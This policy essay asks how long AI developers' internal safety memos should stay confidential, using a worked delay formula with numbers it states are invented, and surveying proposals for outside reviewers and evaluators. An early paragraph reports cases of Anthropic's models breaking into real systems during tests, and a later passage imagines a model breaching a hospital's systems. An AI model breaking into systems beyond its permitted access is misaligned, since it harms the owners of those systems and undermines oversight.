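Defenders of confidential review reply that developers will show a reviewer what they would never publish. Anthropic says it cannot make everything public because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The reviews partly support this argument. Anthropic gave METR an internal critique and admitted to a flawed experiment, and METR could then tell the public about both. Four competitors (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) also took part in a pilot study of the risk from AI agents working inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

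Preparing for a reviewer can uncover problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests, and disclosed three in July 2026. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, staff noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in that had happened in January (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)).

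This doesn't prove that secrecy was necessary, because nobody knows what the companies would have disclosed under a legal duty to publish. The companies also chose what to show, except where a reviewer could look for herself. But confidential review should discourage frank advice less than publication would. The two researchers might not mind a METR employee reading their memo if her report described the argument without naming them. They might still write with her in mind, since METR could be a future employer.

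If the records eventually open, readers can compare them with what the reviewer reported. A reviewer who expects that comparison has a reason to be accurate, just as an adviser does. Anthropic has set no date for releasing the evidence behind METR's November conclusions, so readers may never be able to make the comparison.

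## How to choose a period and combine it with review

A longer delay protects frankness but makes the record less useful, and a small mathematical example can show how to weigh these effects. The numbers are invented because nobody has measured the effects at an AI developer, so the results illustrate the reasoning and are not a basis for recommending a period.

### A formula for the best delay

Suppose that releasing a memo on the day someone writes it would be worth V to the public, and that this value shrinks by the same percentage every year. After T years, release is worth V·e^(−bT), where b is the rate at which the value fades. Staff who expect release are also less frank. If the candour loss from immediate release is C and it fades at a rate a, a release after T years costs C·e^(−aT). The net gain is the difference:

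V·e^(−bT) − C·e^(−aT)

Waiting a little longer gives up some of the value and avoids some of the candour loss. It is worthwhile as long as the loss avoided is larger than the value given up, so the best moment to release is when the two are equal. Solving for that moment gives the best delay, T*:

T* = ln(aC/bV) / (a − b)

The formula applies if the candour loss fades faster than the value (a exceeds b) and waiting helps at the start (aC exceeds bV). If only the first condition holds, immediate release is best.

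Suppose the candour loss from immediate release is twice the value (C = 2V), the loss halves every year, and the value halves every three years. Then a is about 0.69, b is about 0.23, aC/bV is 6, and the best delay is about 3.9 years.

| Delay | Value to the public | Candour loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00V | 2.00V | −1.00V |
| 1 year | 0.79V | 1.00V | −0.21V |
| 2 years | 0.63V | 0.50V | 0.13V |
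| 3.9 years | 0.41V | 0.14V | 0.27V |
| 5 years | 0.31V | 0.06V | 0.25V |
| 10 years | 0.10V | Under 0.01V | 0.10V |
| 25 years | Under 0.01V | Almost nothing | Under 0.01V |

With these numbers, releasing a year too late loses very little of the benefit, while releasing after only one year does more harm than good. A cautious lawmaker could therefore add a year or so to the best guess, but adding twenty years would lose nearly all of the benefit.

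The best delay and the gain from it depend heavily on how fast the candour loss fades. If the loss halved every six months, the best delay would be 2.2 years and the gain 0.51V. If it halved every two years, the best delay would be 9.5 years and the gain only 0.04V, which would hardly justify the effort of running the system. We cannot tell from the Federal Reserve's experience which rate is closer to the truth, because its members only ever spoke under one delay.

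If the value of releasing a record fades at least as fast as the candour loss, delaying release doesn't help. The record should then be released at once if the value (V) exceeds the candour loss (C), and otherwise kept closed, with outside reviewers relied on instead. A memo's chance to change a launch decision disappears this quickly, but its other uses last longer. An outside reviewer can therefore read the memo in time to influence the launch, and a later release can serve the other uses.

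### Adding a reviewer

The fixed period treats every record alike, although some are harmless. Suppose half the records cause no candour loss and the other half cause a loss of 4V each, so the average is still 2V. A perfect reviewer would release the harmless records at once, gaining V on each. The reviewer would hold the others for 5.4 years, the best delay for a 4V loss, gaining 0.19V on each. The average gain is about 0.60V per record, more than twice the 0.27V from the fixed period.

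Real reviewers are more cautious. Suppose one releases only harmless records and keeps everything else closed permanently. Because harmless records are half of the total, she must release more than about 54% of them to beat the fixed period. If each release takes a year, she must release 69%. If each takes longer than about 32 months, she cannot beat the fixed period even by releasing every harmless record. The European Ombudsman's case about X's risk assessment closed 31 months after the journalist's request.

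Mistakenly releasing a damaging record is also harmful. If the record causes a loss of 4V, releasing it immediately results in a net loss of 3V. A reviewer who promptly released every harmless record would lose her whole advantage over the fixed period if she also released about 15% of the damaging ones.

Combining review with a fixed period does better than either alone. Suppose the reviewer can release harmless records early, and any records she hasn't released open after 3.9 years. If she finds only 30% of the harmless records, the average gain is 0.36V, compared with 0.15V for review alone and 0.27V for the fixed period alone. If she finds them all, the average gain is 0.57V, close to the perfect result. The combination does better whatever share she finds, provided review costs little and she seldom releases a damaging record early.

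### What the calculation leaves out

The comparison makes review look better than it is, because people lose candour when they write, before a reviewer has sorted their memos into harmless and damaging. A researcher who cannot predict how a reviewer will classify her memos may be guarded in all of them, so even the harmless ones would be less candid.

The calculation also assumes that the memo exists. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to argue that AI developers may have incentives to "preclude, conceal, or distort" information about risk. Preclusion is the hardest of these to deal with, because a company that avoids tests that might give worrying results, or doesn't ask its staff to write down their doubts, has nothing to release under either rule.

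The formula omits the discipline effect and the more careful decisions executives make when they expect to have to explain themselves, both of which favour a shorter period. It also omits factors that favour a longer one, such as the danger of revealing technical details. The smooth fading it assumes is unrealistic too, since interest in an old warning can rise sharply after an accident.

Subtracting the loss of candour from the public value ignores the fact that they affect different people. The researcher whose career suffers is not compensated by the benefit to everyone else, so even a release with a large net gain could be unfair to her. Removing the names of junior staff would reduce that unfairness, and most readers would lose little.

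### What to publish at once

A combined rule must first separate what the public should see immediately from what can wait. In *Output Transparency vs. Input Transparency*, Sunstein (2016) distinguishes a government's outputs, such as its regulations, findings and risk assessments, from its inputs, meaning who said what to whom inside the government, and why. In an example from an article reposted by The Living Library, the text of the American Constitution is an output, and a transcript of the Constitutional Convention's debates would be an input.

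Sunstein wants governments to publish far more outputs without waiting for a request, because people can use them and publication can improve how institutions perform. He is cautious about disclosing inputs, which he thinks can do little good and a lot of harm. On this view, an AI developer should promptly publish its decision, its reasons, its test results and the facts of any incident, but can keep the researchers' memo confidential.

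*Transparency & Its Discontents*, the libertarian Cato Institute's reply to a draft of Sunstein's paper, objects that inputs and outputs overlap. Data that a government collects is an output, but becomes an input once officials use it to decide how to regulate. The reply predicts that the distinction would break down if officials applied it to their own records. A company's lawyers could likewise call a table of alarming test scores an input because the safety group had discussed it.

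A rule can avoid much of this problem by naming the documents the company must publish instead of asking it to identify outputs. The list could include the decision, the reasons, the complete test results, the advisory group's recommendation and how many members voted each way. The company should also publish a sentence or two on the main objection, because a vote count alone can hide most of the disagreement, as it did at the Federal Reserve. In a group of four or five, colleagues could probably guess who had objected, but the public could not.

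Sunstein's low estimate of the benefits may be right for most office messages, but it seems wrong for advice that contradicts the published reasons. If the company in the invented case announces that its safeguards are strong, the memo calling them weak is one of the few ways to check that announcement. That is a good reason to let someone outside the company, not necessarily a journalist, read the memo early.

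### Opening the rest in stages

Woods (2018), in *The Transparency Tax*, calls a rule that opens a secret after a set time a "sunrise provision". He suggests using such provisions for meeting minutes and adds that more can be disclosed as time passes. He also cites a 2013 news report that the Senate's tax writers had promised senators 50 years of secrecy for their suggestions on tax reform. This example suggests that people may choose too long a period for their own records, which is a reason to have someone else set it.

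**Extensions.** A fixed period needs a way to handle records that would still be harmful to release when it ends. The company could apply to an independent body, identify the passages it wanted to keep confidential and explain the harm. The body could grant one more year, publish its reasons and require a new application for any further extension. If the body failed to answer in time, those passages would become public. This reverses the European rule on unanswered requests and puts the burden of delay on the party that wants secrecy. Dangerous technical details would have to stay confidential until the body decided, so that an overworked office did not release instructions for an attack by missing a deadline.

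The design still depends on the quality of the body. Woods warns that trusted intermediaries may be ineffective, or may even encourage unearned trust. If the body published each decision, along with the number of applications it granted and refused, outsiders could at least notice if it always agreed with the companies.

**Separate annexes for security details.** The two researchers could argue in the main text of their memo that the safeguards fail against a patient attacker, and put the steps of the attack in an annex. The main text would be released on schedule, and the annex once the danger had passed. Separating the two while writing takes much less work than having lawyers black out passages years later. A manager might tell staff to put awkward arguments in the annex too, so an outside reviewer should read both parts and be able to move those arguments back to the main text.

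**Early release after a serious incident.** An incident can make an old warning far more useful. With the invented half-lives above, immediate release is better than waiting under the formula once the warning's value to the public is at least three times the remaining candour loss. Two years after the memo, that loss would be 0.50V, so an incident would have to raise the warning's value from 0.63V to at least 1.5V. A break-in to a hospital's systems by a model might well do that, but a brief outage would not.

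If the public sees files early only after something has gone wrong, most of the reassurances it sees early will be mistaken ones, which gives advisers who doubt a risk another reason to keep quiet. Three precautions would help. The independent body, rather than the company or a minister, should decide whether an incident is serious enough for early release. It should release the whole file, including the evidence that made the reassurance reasonable at the time, but withhold the names of junior staff until the normal date.

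### Which date should start the period

A model's release is a convenient starting event because developers already prepare public documents for it. But launches are hurried, and staff who had to sort and catalogue records in the same week would probably do it badly. A rule based on release would also miss models that a company uses only internally, and it would give the impression that nothing risky happens before a launch.

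A calendar of quarterly releases works better. All the records from one quarter could open together five years after the quarter ends, so memos from January and March 2027 would both open on April 1, 2032. Grouping them delays some records by up to three months, which reduces their value by about 6% under the invented numbers, but the company can plan the work, and outsiders will notice if a batch does not appear.

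If a dispute runs across two quarters, readers could see the warning three months before the reply. A sensible remedy is to file records with the decision they concern if the company makes one within a year, and otherwise by the date of the record. With this limit, a company that never decides cannot keep its records closed indefinitely.

### Proposals made for AI

Several proposals would open up AI developers' reasoning, most of them through outside readers or prompt reports. The most detailed, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), recommends that independent evaluators work inside developers continuously, with access like that of employees who assess similar risks. Evaluators could see board minutes and records of deployment decisions, attend important meetings, and compare what staff tell them with the written procedures. They would publish detailed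 reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information on narrow grounds, and the evaluators would say whether a redaction mattered to their conclusions.

This proposal would get the researchers' memo to an outside reader quickly, but the paper acknowledges two difficulties. Staff may censor themselves when evaluators are present, or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators cannot see. Sharing board minutes may also make it easier for a court to demand them, which gives developers a reason to withhold them. A law could reduce the second difficulty by ensuring that a record keeps its full legal protection when shown to an evaluator. The paper's recommendations set no date for opening the records themselves.

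*Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, comes closer to proposing that deliberation be published. It recommends public reports that collect the evidence about a company's risks, including interviews with relevant employees. Independent experts would check the company's redactions against a published policy and say whether any important evidence was removed. The essay recommends these reports over safety cases, which are documents arguing that a model is safe, because researchers who have to argue for safety might stop looking for danger. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* instead proposes that companies publish their safety cases, with redactions where necessary.

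The essay responds to the objection that developers should have to prove their models safe by predicting that they would write bad safety cases and carry on. That is plausible, but a public safety case would still make a later release rule more useful, because it commits the company to definite claims that readers can compare with the internal memos once those are released. A risk report that draws no conclusion gives readers less to compare.

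In the earlier paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues suggest delaying publication, but only of facts. Developers would first tell auditors and regulators how an internal model is related to the company's public ones, then publish this information after a short delay so that competitors learn less about the company's plans.

At the other extreme, the *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends making nearly all frontier AI research public immediately, including algorithms, code and documentation, as part of an agreement between the United States and China. Its main argument is that outside experts could then criticise safety cases properly, instead of leaving that to officials advised by the companies they regulate. In the formula, this assumes that V is very large. The plan concedes that companies might avoid research that could make them look bad. It estimates very roughly that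 67% of algorithmic advances would leak, compared with 47% if researchers worked inside a secure site and the public saw only redacted reports. The leaks in that alternative would occur mainly because researchers could still carry ideas out when they left. The plan covers code and experiments more clearly than arguments between colleagues, so the researchers' dispute might still stay private.

None of these proposals sets a fixed period after which a developer's deliberative records would open. No other prominent proposal seems to set one either, although a lesser-known one may.

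### Two memos about one model

Suppose the researchers in the invented case write their memo in January 2027, and the chief executive approves the model in February. In April an official at the EU's AI Office writes a memo arguing that the office should demand tighter monitoring. Her superiors disagree, and the office closes the matter in September without acting. A combined rule might treat the two memos as follows.

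| | Researchers' memo | Official's memo |
|---|---|---|
| Published at once | Company's decision, reasons, test results, recommendation and vote | Office's decision to close the matter, with reasons |
| Who can read the memo early | Outside evaluator | Anyone whose access request succeeds |
| Normal release | April 1, 2032, five years after the quarter of the decision | October 1, 2029, two years after the quarter in which the matter closed |
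| If the matter never closes | Not applicable | July 1, 2032, five years after the quarter of the memo |
| Extensions | One year at a time, from the independent body | The same |
| Attack details | Annex, until safe | The same |

The researchers' memo would stay confidential for five years because the Federal Reserve has tried that delay without the collapse in debate that its chairman predicted. Under the formula, a delay slightly longer than the best one also seems to do little harm, if the invented numbers are even roughly right. The researchers' company would need a legal duty to keep the memo until the five years ended, which California's retention rule does not impose.

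The official gets a shorter period partly because she exercises public power and usually has a more secure job. If the candour loss from her memo were only as large as its value (C = V), with the same half-lives as before, the best delay would be 2.4 years, and two years would work almost as well. Her period starts when the matter closes because releasing the memo during an investigation could show the developer how to answer the office's questions or how reluctant the office was to act.

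Heremans (2011), in *Public Access to Documents*, found that the EU's Court of Justice had made it considerably harder for institutions to show that disclosing internal documents would harm their decision-making once an administrative decision was final. The court ruled similarly on internal legal advice in *MyTravel*. A rule that closed every official memo for two years would therefore take away a right that people already have. The fixed period for the official's memo should be a maximum, and anyone should still be able to request the memo sooner.

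Heremans thought the court had gone too far. She warned that officials might give their advice orally, and that the European Commission could lose frank expert advice in fields where a lot of money is at stake. Frontier AI is such a field, so her warning is a reason not to publish the official's memo on the day the matter closes. The two-year period is a compromise, and no direct evidence supports it.

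If the official's memo quotes the researchers, their words would come out with the memo in 2029 instead of 2032, and developers would have a reason to send the AI Office as little as possible. The office should therefore black out those quotations until the company's own file opens, and mark them so that readers know what is missing.

If the model caused serious harm in 2028, one independent body should decide whether to release both files early. Otherwise, the company might want to publish only the records showing that the regulator had failed to act, and the regulator might want to publish only those showing that the company had ignored its staff.
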